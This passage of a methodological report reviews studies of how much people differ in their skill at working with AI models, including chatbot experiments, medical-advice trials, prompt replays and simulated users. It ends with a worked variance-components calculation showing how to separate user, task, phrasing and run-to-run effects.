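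People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for answering alone and one for answering with an AI model, predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model that gave each person one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 across everyone. It was 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79) in the subgroup who answered six questions alone, where solo ability is measured best. If abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 72% of people in the top half for solo ability are also in the top half for ability with an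 AI model. At a correlation of 0.34, about 61% are.

The correlation between solo and assisted ability would probably be below 1 even if they were the same ability. When Riedl and Weidmann compared the subgroup's results in two rounds of solo work, they estimated a correlation of 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.98. That interval overlaps the one for solo and assisted ability. So there is good evidence for a separate skill, but its size is uncertain.

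The skill seems to carry over between questions. Riedl and Weidmann split the questions into those the AI could usually answer alone and those it couldn't, and estimated how much each person gained on each set. The two gains had a correlation of 0.80. On average, people improved on both sets, whereas people who only copied the model's answers would have gained nothing on the second.

The variance of ability between people fell by 59%, from 1.39 when they worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with a model. Riedl and Weidmann describe this as a 59% narrowing of the gap between the best and worst users, but gaps are better measured in standard deviations, which fell by about 35%, from 1.18 to 0.76. Their appendix gives the standard deviation of solo ability as 0.85, which would make the fall only about 10%. They also note that some of the narrowing comes from the test itself, because people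 who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve.

**Users and difficulty.** The test behind the earlier finding that no users gained especially much on harder questions could easily have missed differences that would matter to a company. In simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between user and difficulty only if the interaction's variance was at least 16% of the variance in how much people gained from the AI. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 in log-odds, or about 15 percentage points for someone with an even chance of success.

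A more structured analysis found that people who were good at working with a model gained more on questions the model tended to get right. The 95% interval for this interaction excluded zero, but including it and three related interactions improved predictions only slightly.

Part of the skill of working with AI may be thinking about what the AI knows or needs to know. Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 rate people's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of this thinking. Higher ratings were associated with better results when people worked with a model, but had no clear link to their results when they worked alone. The ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability, so they account for only about 5% of the variance in that part. They may also simply reflect better prompts, since GPT-4.1 rated the prompts themselves.

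All these results come from multiple-choice questions and two models released in 2024. If a newer model answers nearly every question correctly, anyone who pastes in the question and copies the answer will score close to 100%, and the differences between users will almost disappear. Open-ended work doesn't have this ceiling. Each person also used only one model, so we can't tell from the data whether different people do better with different models.

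### Skill can depend on how accurate the model is

Users differ in how readily they accept a model's answers, and whether accepting them readily helps depends on how often the model is right. For example, one employee might accept every total the model gives, while a colleague checks each one and corrects half of the wrong totals but mistakenly changes a tenth of the right ones.

| | Accepts every total | Checks every total |
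|---|---|---|
| Model right on 95% of folders | 95% | 88% |
| Model right on 60% of folders | 60% | 74% |

The employee who accepts everything looks more skilled with the accurate model and less skilled with the other. Neither has changed.

Riedl and Weidmann measured this in the earlier experiment with ready-made AI advice, where 1,338 people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. They separated each person's general judgment from their deference to the AI, which improves results when the AI is right and worsens them when it is wrong. People differed nearly as much in deference as in judgment on two of the three tasks, and about half as much on the third.

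A user component is therefore specific to the model in the study. A team that switches to a more accurate model can't assume that the same employees will do best, or that the differences between them will stay the same size.

### Why a large gap in the average says little about users

Adding people to a test can greatly lower the score without showing that some people are better than others. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Participants each imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose one of five next steps, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might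 explain the symptoms.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right next step about as often as the people with models, and was better at naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where performance was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below their score when tested without users, so some information had failed to reach the model. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later.

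None of this measures the variance between users. If about a third of answers name a relevant condition, every user may have a one-in-three chance of getting such an answer, or a third of users may succeed every time while the rest always fail. The company should change the product for everyone in the first case, but find out what the successful third do differently in the second. The incomplete opening messages suggest that users differ, but each of the 30 conversations came from a different combination of model and scenario, so the messages may instead be incomplete because some scenarios are harder to describe.

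The data allow only an imprecise estimate of how much users differ in skill, because 803 of the 997 people who used a model did two scenarios and nobody did more. By the method used for pairs of invoice folders, the standard deviation between users in choosing the next step would have to be about 13 percentage points to reach two standard errors. The study was large enough to measure the averages well, but more scenarios per person would have improved an estimate of user skill far more than more people would. Its data are public, so other researchers can attempt the estimate.

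Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, and ran ten for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right next step or none did. Real people's results varied much more. The simulated patients all used the same model and instructions, so they were more like one user trying ten times than ten different users.

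The simulations didn't predict the averages well either. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing the next step, with wide margins of error. There was no relationship between simulated and real results for naming medical conditions.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models may respond with better questions and lose less information, so the gap may not be the same size in current products.

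### Do people get better with experience?

If users differ because some have had more practice, training or time might close the gap. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* on learning curves (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. It sampled one week in February 2026 and used Claude itself to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

| Comparison | Experienced users' lead |
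|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow type of task | about 3 |
| Same type of task, also adjusted for model, use and country | about 4 |

The drop from 5 points to 3 suggests that experienced users did better partly because they brought tasks on which Claude succeeds more often. The remaining 3-point lead can't come from differences between the task types Anthropic distinguished, such as valuing a company or writing a haiku. But users still choose their own task within each type, and one company may be easier to value than another.

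Anthropic considers three explanations for experienced users' lead. The most hopeful is that people learn from using Claude. Experienced users worked with Claude more collaboratively and were less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction, as one might expect if they had learned what works.

But early adopters may have started out more technical or better at explaining what they want, and none of the controls measure that directly. In a sample from a single week, everyone with a year's experience also signed up a year ago, so no adjustment to the data can separate the effect of experience from the effect of differences between early and later adopters.

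People who get poor results may also leave. Suppose that half of new users succeed 58% of the time and the other half 82%, for an average of 70%. If half of the weaker group quit within six months and all of the stronger group stay, the average among those who remain is 74%. This reproduces the four-point lead without any user becoming more skilled.

To test for learning, a company has to follow the same people over time, including those who stop using the model, and give them comparable tasks. It also has to compare them with new users at each date, because the model may improve in the meantime. An employer could do this more easily than Anthropic could, by giving a random half of its staff early access and testing everyone with the same folders six months later.

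Using Claude as the scorer is another weakness. If it tends to rate long, cooperative conversations as successful regardless of the outcome, some of the lead comes from the scoring.

Even if learning explains experienced users' whole lead, experience accounts for only a small part of the differences between users. A 4-point gap between two groups of equal size produces, by itself, a standard deviation of 2 points. Users with the same experience may differ far more than that.

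### Knowledge of the subject and practice with prompts

*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) gives some reason to think that knowing the subject helps users more than learning to write better prompts, the training companies often offer when results are uneven. The study covered 36 students in a graduate data science course in spring 2025. They rated their own technical, AI and communication experience, then did four homework assignments with the Gemini assistant built into their programming software.

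| Experience | Change in grade per unit | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | +6.1 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| AI models | −3.1 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Communication | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.38 |

Technical experience was the only clear predictor of grades, though its interval is wide and nearly includes zero. The interval for AI experience runs from about −8 to +2, so a large benefit from it looks unlikely in this class. But students rated their own experience, and people who use chatbots every day may rate themselves highly without being good at using them for data analysis.

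Ma and colleagues also gave the students short, timed tasks, some with AI and some without. Technically experienced students did significantly better than less experienced ones on the tasks without AI, but not on the tasks with it. Ma and colleagues conclude that AI may offset the advantage of experience under time pressure. This is weak evidence, because a difference can be significant in one condition and not in the other even if experience matters equally in both. A test of the interaction between experience and AI would compare the two differences directly.

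Other studies are less clear about which kind of experience matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) compared users with different levels of subject knowledge and AI literacy on 20 measures. The only significant difference was between levels of AI literacy, in how often users identified household appliances. Even if neither factor had any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 64% of the time.

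*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, about half of them with leading models from mid-2025. One task had enough successes to test whether some people benefited more from the models than others. Neither earlier experience with AI (p = 0.12) nor experience in biology (p = 0.27) made a significant difference. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI models, which may have reduced the importance of earlier practice. Their experience in biology also varied little, since 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of it.

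*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared users by what they typed instead of how much experience they reported. The researchers sorted 66 robotics students into four groups based on their prompts to a tutor built on GPT-5. Some students mostly asked for code, some for help with errors and some for explanations, and the prompts also differed in quality. Performance on the programming tasks did not differ significantly between the groups.

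The groups were too small to rule out an important effect. The smallest had 8 students and the largest 33, and a comparison between them would reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Prompting style may also matter more with an ordinary chatbot than with these tutors. One version of the tutor didn't answer until the student had improved a poor prompt, and the other replied with questions instead of solutions.

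Prompting style did correlate with differences in learning. The 8 students who wrote clear prompts and asked for explanations improved more from the pre-session test to the post-session test than the average across the groups. A team therefore has to decide which outcome to use as its measure of skill. An employee who asks why a discount applies may finish no more folders today but need less help next month, and a score based only on today's totals won't show that later benefit.

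### How large are the differences?

Some studies publish the standard deviation between users. *ComplLLM* (2026) tested a method for training language models to find information that complements what a human decision-maker already knows. Its analysis modeled each participant's baseline accuracy separately from their benefit from each kind of AI help. Participants hardly differed without AI (standard deviation 0.10 in log-odds), but their benefit from the method's signals varied much more (0.46). A team that had tested these people only without AI would have concluded that they were about equally able and missed that some gained a lot from the help and others little.

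The table puts these figures next to those from Riedl and Weidmann.

| Study | What differs between people | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Weidmann, chatbot | Ability alone | 1.18 (0.85 in the appendix) |
| Riedl and Weidmann, chatbot | Ability with the model | 0.76 |
| Riedl and Weidmann, ready-made advice | Judgment | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Riedl and Weidmann, ready-made advice | Deference to the AI | 0.45 to 0.73 |
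| *ComplLLM* | Accuracy without AI | 0.10 |
| *ComplLLM* | Benefit from the AI's signals | 0.46 |

For someone with an even chance of success, a difference of 0.76 changes that chance by about 18 percentage points, and a difference of 0.10 changes it by only 2 or 3. The figures for working alone differ by a factor of about ten, probably because the tasks and participants were so different. A mathematics question separates people who know the method from people who don't, while other decisions may be about equally hard for everyone. A company planning an invoice study can use the table to see which values are plausible, but it needs its own pilot to learn how much its employees differ.

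Differences between users may also depend on how strong the model is. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with models that look up documents before they reply. Results varied more with the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters, than with models of 8 and 70 billion. Users may matter more when the model is weak, because they have more mistakes to catch. Luck could also explain some of the extra variation, since right-or-wrong scores vary most when the chance of success is near 50%. Separating the two explanations requires estimating how much of the variation comes from users, using several questions per person with each model.

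## Separating what users type from what else they do

Suppose two of the employees in Part B finish ten points apart. The weaker one may have written confusing prompts, left out a discount the model needed, or accepted wrong totals that a colleague would have checked. The live scores look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A standard template might fix confusing prompts, a checklist would help with missing facts, and an employee who accepts wrong totals needs practice checking them.

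### Three ways a user affects the result

Phrasing is how a user words a request. One employee might write "What does this customer owe?" and another "total due pls", but both ask for the same thing and supply the same facts.

Users also choose what information and instructions to give. An employee who knows that the customer gets 5% off for early payment can say so, and another may tell the model to list every invoice before adding them up. These choices can change from one message to the next. Riedl and Weidmann found that changes in how much a person's messages took account of what the AI knew predicted the quality of its replies.

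Once the model has replied, the user can ask a follow-up question, check the total, correct a mistake or submit the answer unchanged. The experiment with ready-made AI advice isolates part of this, because participants typed no prompts and could only decide whether to follow the advice. According to Riedl and Weidmann, participants achieved 21–38% of the gain they would have had by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

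When people write their own prompts, the wording and user components overlap, because their phrasing habits count toward the user component. A team that adds the wording component from Part A to the user component from Part B therefore counts some of the effect of phrasing twice. The effect of missing information, however, counts only toward the user component, because a prompt that leaves out the discount isn't a rewording of one that mentions it.

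### Replaying the prompts

Replaying the opening prompts from Part B without their users takes four steps:

1. Save each opening prompt from the live sessions, with the attached files and the model's settings.
2. Send each prompt to the model several times as separate calls.
3. Score the replies against the answer key and average the scores for each user.
4. Write several paraphrases of each prompt that keep its information and instructions, and run those in the same way.

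Here are invented results for three employees, averaged over so many folders and runs that chance hardly matters:

| | Opening prompts, replayed | Paraphrases of those prompts | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Employee 2 | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Employee 3 | 58% | 58% | 60% |

Paraphrases of employee 1's and employee 2's prompts both score 70%, so the two employees supply as much useful information as each other, but employee 1's own phrasing lowers the score by 8 points. Employee 2 also gains 14 points after the model's first reply. Paraphrasing employee 3's prompts doesn't raise their score, so they probably lack information, and employee 3 gains only 2 points from the rest of the conversation.

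Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Different users' prompts, replayed | Phrasing and information together |
| One user's prompts and their paraphrases | Phrasing |
| Different users' prompts, averaged over paraphrases | Information and instructions |
| One user's live results and replayed opening prompts | Everything the user does after the first reply |
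| The model's last answer and the answer the user submits | The final decision to accept, change or reject |

The last comparison needs only the saved conversations. The one above it needs care because some users deliberately open with a short message and add details when the model asks for them. In a replay, the model's question counts as a wrong answer because it contains no total, which makes these users' prompts look worse than they are.

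### Good prompts and repeated attempts

*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) shows how far live outcomes can differ from the quality of single prompts. Each of the 120 students in the experiment had taken one programming course and described eight small problems to a code-writing model. They couldn't edit the code, but if it failed the tests, they could revise the description and try again, or move on. Only 24% of attempts worked, but students eventually solved 57% of the problems.

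The researchers also replayed the prompts, because a student may have been lucky with a bad prompt or unlucky with a good one. The replays had an average success rate of 22%. To save money, the researchers ran them on a different, slightly weaker model, so the gap between 22% and 24% is not evidence about the students.

The rise from 24% to 57% doesn't prove that students improved their prompts either. Someone with a fixed 24% chance on each attempt would succeed within three attempts 56% of the time. In eight cases, students succeeded by sending the same prompt again. To measure how well users revise prompts, a team can rerun each user's first and last prompts several times and compare the average results, which removes the benefit of a lucky final run.

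In the replays, prompts by students who had programmed only in the course succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 24% for prompts by students with other programming experience.

### Phrasing or information?

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used 1,749 prompts by 80 students from the same experiment to find out whether phrasing or missing information caused the failures. To test phrasing, they replaced technical terms with terms that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and ran the original and changed prompts on two Llama models. Most of the 65 replacements had little effect, and correcting students' terms didn't reliably help. Some of the harmful replacements also changed the request. For example, "print" and "return" are different instructions, and a "set" is a different kind of data from a "list".

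To test the effect of the information in prompts, experienced teachers listed the facts that each problem required and checked which ones the students had included. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The teachers compiled the lists partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of the association comes from how the lists were made. Students also stopped when a prompt worked, so the last prompts include some that succeeded by luck. Adding the missing fact to failed prompts and running them again would be a better test.

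How students got stuck supports the same conclusion, though. Some kept revising their prompts and getting results they had already seen. They eventually solved 30% of those problems, compared with 72% of the others, and three quarters of their edits while stuck added no new fact. The students wrote for a model from 2021, and current models may fill in more of the missing details.

### Intent, phrasing and residual uncertainty

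Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, separate phrasing from the content of a request without involving any users. They asked models for numerical estimates in five areas, including personal finance and transport. Each question had 12 versions that differed in details such as income, and they treated each version as a separate intent. They made ten paraphrases of each question by chained translation, in which a model translates the text through several very different languages and back into English. They used GPT-4.1 to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Each model answered every prompt 25 times.

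Applying the law of total variance twice divides the variance of the answers into three parts:

intent = Var(E[v | I])

phrasing = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)]

residual uncertainty = E[Var(v | p)]

Here v is the answer, I is the intent and p is the exact prompt. Kunievsky and Evans scale the answers so that the three parts add up to 1. The first part measures how much the average answer changes with the details of the request, and the second measures how much that average changes between paraphrases. The third measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

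The study covered LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. Most of the variance in the two smallest models was residual. Intent's share was about the same in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma as in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, so size was not the only factor.

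Phrasing also had a larger share in the larger models. A smaller residual would raise the shares of both intent and phrasing, but phrasing also grew relative to intent. Kunievsky and Evans interpret this as greater sensitivity to superficial features of the text. Alternatively, some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, and the larger models may have responded to those changes. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge this possibility but argue that it is unlikely to explain differences between models, since all of them received the same paraphrases. That argument is weaker if better models respond more to small changes in meaning.

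The shares of variance also depend on which details the researchers choose. If the incomes in a tax question range from $20,000 to $500,000, intent will explain more of the variance than if they range from $50,000 to $60,000. Similarly, in replays of real prompts, information will explain a large share of the variance if the employees know very different things about the customers.

### When people adapt their prompts to a better model

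People write different prompts for different models, so a model upgrade can change what they type. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) used replays to measure how much this change contributes to the benefit of an upgrade. In December 2023, 1,893 people each tried at least ten times to recreate a picture by describing it to an image model. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. Software scored how closely each image resembled the original. These are older image models, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current text models.

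Jahani and colleagues later sent the prompts from the first two groups to both models. For each prompt, they averaged the scores of ten images from each model. The table gives the average gain in similarity over the baseline, which is DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

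The total gain, 0.0164, is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of it, which Jahani and colleagues call the model effect. The other 49%, the prompting effect, is the additional gain from the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3.

This split depends on the order of the calculation. Starting with the new prompts on the old model gives a gain of only 0.0020, or 12% of the total, which leaves 88% for the model. The order matters because the new prompts helped only when the new model ran them. The order that Jahani and colleagues chose suits a company that has upgraded its model and wants to know what it would lose if employees kept their old prompts. Their estimate of the prompting effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small part of the total gain to most of it.

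The prompting effect combines how users phrased their prompts with what information they included. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that they added description. Jahani and colleagues didn't test which changes helped. The effect also partly reflects how users responded to earlier images, since they saw each image before writing the next prompt.

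Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which didn't help people who wanted to copy a particular picture. A model that paraphrases employees' prompts for a replay may do the same, so its paraphrases need the same checks as the templates in Part A. GPT-4 also changed 59% of the prompts in the ordinary DALL-E 3 group, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the replays for that group didn't always test exactly what people had typed.

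### Why replay breaks down in long conversations

Replay worked for all ten attempts in the image study because the models had no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to be complete. In an ordinary conversation, later messages respond to earlier replies. Suppose the model gives a total of €1,250 and the employee writes, "You forgot the discount." In a replay, the model may include the discount in its total. The saved message is then wrong and may lead the model to subtract the discount twice.

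*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays whole conversations with the model's earlier replies changed and the user's messages kept the same, to find out how the model's own words affect its later answers. As the paper points out, this excludes any effect that comes from users adapting to the changed replies. A study of user skill would need to include that adaptation, because it is part of what the study is trying to measure.

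**Resampling the last reply.** The team can keep a conversation up to the user's final message and regenerate only the last reply. The user's messages still fit the replies before them, but the result leaves out the effect of chance earlier in the conversation. Suppose half of all conversations start well and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half start badly and succeed 40%. The total variance of a right-or-wrong result is 0.2275. Resampling the last reply captures only the variance that remains once the start is fixed, which averages 0.165, or 73% of the total.

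Fixed conversation histories matter less when comparing models. In *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversation, using a weaker model to write the earlier replies changed the models' scores but usually not their ranking.

The team can also save a conversation partway through and let people continue it from there. For example, it could show all 12 employees the same conversation, ending with a wrong total from the model, and see who catches the mistake. Everyone starts with the same prompt and reply, so the differences come from what people do next. Using several conversations, some with correct totals, would also show who rejects good answers.

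Branching can also measure the effect of chance if the team generates several replies at the saved point and randomly assigns employees to continue from them. But three replies at each of four points make 3⁴ = 81 conversations for one folder, so branching is practical only at one or two points. People who take over someone else's conversation may also behave differently than they would in their own.

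### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model told to play a person with a certain goal. It reads each new reply before writing the next message, so the team can rerun a whole conversation as often as it likes. But several comparisons from 2026 found that models don't behave much like people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. This benchmark tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but most general-purpose simulators led to higher rates, up to 77.8%. The simulators tended to volunteer more details and complain less than people did. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

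Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which requires the company's records to end in an exact state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. They were also playing a role, and a small departure from the script can make a conversation fail the check even if the agent did nothing wrong.

A more realistic simulator is hard to make. In a small test with GPT-5-mini, Zhou and colleagues gave the simulator instructions based on their own findings about how people behave. Some features became more lifelike, but the overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

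*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods of simulating users with 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Simulated users averaged between 309 and 2,102 words with six of the methods, and 90 with the seventh, a model trained on real users' messages. Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. The comparison may overstate how much easier simulated users are to satisfy, because it includes only real conversations in which the user took at least four turns. This excludes people who got what they wanted from the first reply.

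A good rating from an automated judge isn't evidence that simulated users are realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judging the quality of users' messages gave simulated users a higher average score than users in the reference conversations (0.851 against 0.772), partly because it gave higher scores to longer exchanges.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people for 18 tasks, three for each success rate possible in five runs with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded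 in three of the five simulated runs.

Some of that mismatch is probably luck, since a task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. The average success rates over all six levels were much closer: 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with people. A simulator can therefore get the average roughly right and still predict poorly which tasks are hard.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulator's results were also a less reliable guide to results for the second group. A team can give simulators different personas, but the spread between them depends on which personas the team chose, so that spread can't be used to estimate the user component. If the simulators all get identical instructions,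 the spread may nearly vanish, as it did among Bean and colleagues' simulated patients.

Simulated users are more useful for trying out many versions of a product before testing a few with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. Simulated users can also give a rough estimate of how much long conversations vary by chance, although the estimate includes the randomness of both the model under test and the model playing the user.

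## Calculating the components

Replaying users' prompts produces a table of scores, from which the analyst calculates one variance for each source. When every user does every task and every prompt is run the same number of times, the calculation needs only averages, subtraction and division.

In an invented example, 10 users each write one opening prompt for each of the same 12 invoice folders. The team sends each of the 120 prompts to the model five times, with no further input from the user, and scores the 600 replies from 0 to 100 for how much of the folder each gets right. Differences between users therefore reflect only what they typed, including the facts they supplied, and not how well they would have checked the replies.

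### From averages to mean squares

The ten users' averages, each over 60 replies, are 57, 60, 63, 66, 67, 69, 71, 73, 75 and 79, and their mean is 68. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 420. Dividing that sum by nine, one less than the number of users, gives a variance of 46.67. A mean square is this variance multiplied by the number of scores behind each average, so the mean square for users is 46.67 × 60 = 2,800.

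The analyst gets the other three mean squares in similar ways:

- **Tasks.** The 12 task averages, each over 50 replies, have a variance of 208, and 208 × 50 = 10,400.
- **User-by-task.** For each user and task, the analyst takes the average of the five runs, subtracts the user's average and the task's average, and adds back the overall mean. The remainder is how much better or worse this user did on this task than the two averages predict. The remainders have a variance of 80, and 80 × 5 = 400.
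- **Runs.** The five scores in each cell have a variance, and its average over the 120 cells is 100.

The multiplication puts all four figures on the same scale. If runs were the only source of variation, each mean square would be near 100, so the 2,800 for users is far too large to be due to chance.

### From mean squares to components

A mean square mixes several components, and the analyst has to work out which ones. Consider a user's average over 12 tasks and 60 replies. It contains the user's own effect, the average of 12 user-by-task effects and the average of 60 run effects. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n, so

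variance of the users' averages = σ²(U) + σ²(TU) / 12 + σ²(R) / 60

There is no task term because all the users did the same tasks, so a hard folder lowered every user's average equally. Multiplying by 60 gives the expected mean square for users, which is the average value of the mean square over many repetitions of the study. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table. The degrees of freedom are the number of independent deviations that went into each mean square.

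| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 11 | 10,400 | σ²(R) + 5σ²(TU) + 50σ²(T) |
| Users | 9 | 2,800 | σ²(R) + 5σ²(TU) + 60σ²(U) |
| User-by-task | 99 | 400 | σ²(R) + 5σ²(TU) |
| Runs | 480 | 100 | σ²(R) |

SAS's *The VARCOMP Procedure*, a manual page for statistics software, has the same table for a factory study, with parts for tasks and operators for users. Each row contains everything in some row below it plus one new component, so the analyst can subtract and divide:

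- runs: 100
- user-by-task: (400 − 100) / 5 = 60
- users: (2,800 − 400) / 60 = 40
- tasks: (10,400 − 400) / 50 = 200

The components add up to 400, the variance of the score for one reply to one randomly chosen user's prompt for one randomly chosen folder. Half of it comes from tasks, a quarter from runs, 15% from the user-by-task interaction and 10% from users. The user component is 40, and its square root is about 6.3, so users typically differ from the average user by about 6 points. Under JMP's definitions of the factory terms, repeatability is 100, reproducibility is 40 + 60 = 100, and gauge R&R is their sum, 200.

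### Why raw averages overstate a component

The subtraction is needed because the variance of the users' averages, 46.7, overstates the user component by 60/12 + 100/60 = 6.7. Each average still contains some luck and some of the user's strengths and weaknesses on these particular folders.

The error is modest here because each user has 60 scores. If each user had done three folders with one run each, the averages would have a variance of about 40 + 60/3 + 100/3 = 93, more than twice the true component. The error is larger for the interaction because each cell has only five runs. Its raw figure is 80 instead of 60, and with one run per cell it would be about 160.

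In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to right-or-wrong scores. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each, and computed each model's success rate on every problem. To estimate how much the problems differ in difficulty, they subtracted a fifth of the average run variance from the variance of those success rates.

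### How much of the interaction is phrasing?

The user-by-task component of 60 has at least two possible causes. A user may have left out a fact that one folder required, or may have worded the prompt for that folder in a way the model handled badly. The replays can't separate these causes because each user wrote only one prompt per folder.

The part of the study without people helps here. Suppose the team writes five equivalent wordings of a complete request for each of the 12 tasks and runs each wording five times. The wordings are nested in tasks, so the expected mean square for wordings within tasks is σ²(R) + 5σ²(W within T). If that mean square is 220 and the run variance is again 100, the component is

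(220 − 100) / 5 = 24

Surface wording could therefore account for 24 of the 60, or 40%. The other 36 would then reflect the content of the prompts, such as which discounts a user mentioned for which customer.

This reading assumes that users' phrasings of the same request vary as much as the team's five wordings. If employees write more carelessly than the team, phrasing accounts for more than 24. The reading also assumes that users have no lasting phrasing habits, because the average effect of a habit belongs to the user component. If habits produced half of the phrasing variance, 12 would belong to the user component and only 12 to the interaction. The team can test the first assumption by paraphrasing a sample of the users' own prompts and replaying them.

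### How little ten users reveal

A component is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on how many levels of the factor the study included. Satterthwaite's method gives an approximate interval in two steps. The analyst first works out how many degrees of freedom the component effectively has. For a component calculated from the difference between two mean squares, M₁ and M₂, with d₁ and d₂ degrees of freedom, that number is

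ν = (M₁ − M₂)² / (M₁² / d₁ + M₂² / d₂)

For users it is 2,400² / (2,800² / 9 + 400² / 99) = 6.6. The 95% interval then runs from

ν × component / χ²(0.975, ν) to ν × component / χ²(0.025, ν)

where χ² stands for the points that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Those points are about 15.4 and 1.5, so the interval for the user component runs from 264 / 15.4 to 264 / 1.5, or from about 17 to 175.

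| Source | Component | 95% interval | As a standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 | 98 to 609 | 9.9 to 24.7 |
| Users | 40 | 17 to 175 | 4.1 to 13.2 |
| User-by-task | 60 | 43 to 91 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| Runs | 100 | 88 to 114 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| Wordings within tasks | 24 | 13 to 60 | 3.6 to 7.8 |

The study clearly shows that users differ, but the data are consistent with a typical difference of anywhere from 4 to 13 points. If the estimates of the other components are about right, users could account for 5% to 33% of the variance. The estimate in the wordings row is similarly uncertain. Its interval reaches 60, so wording might explain nearly all of the interaction or only a small part of it.

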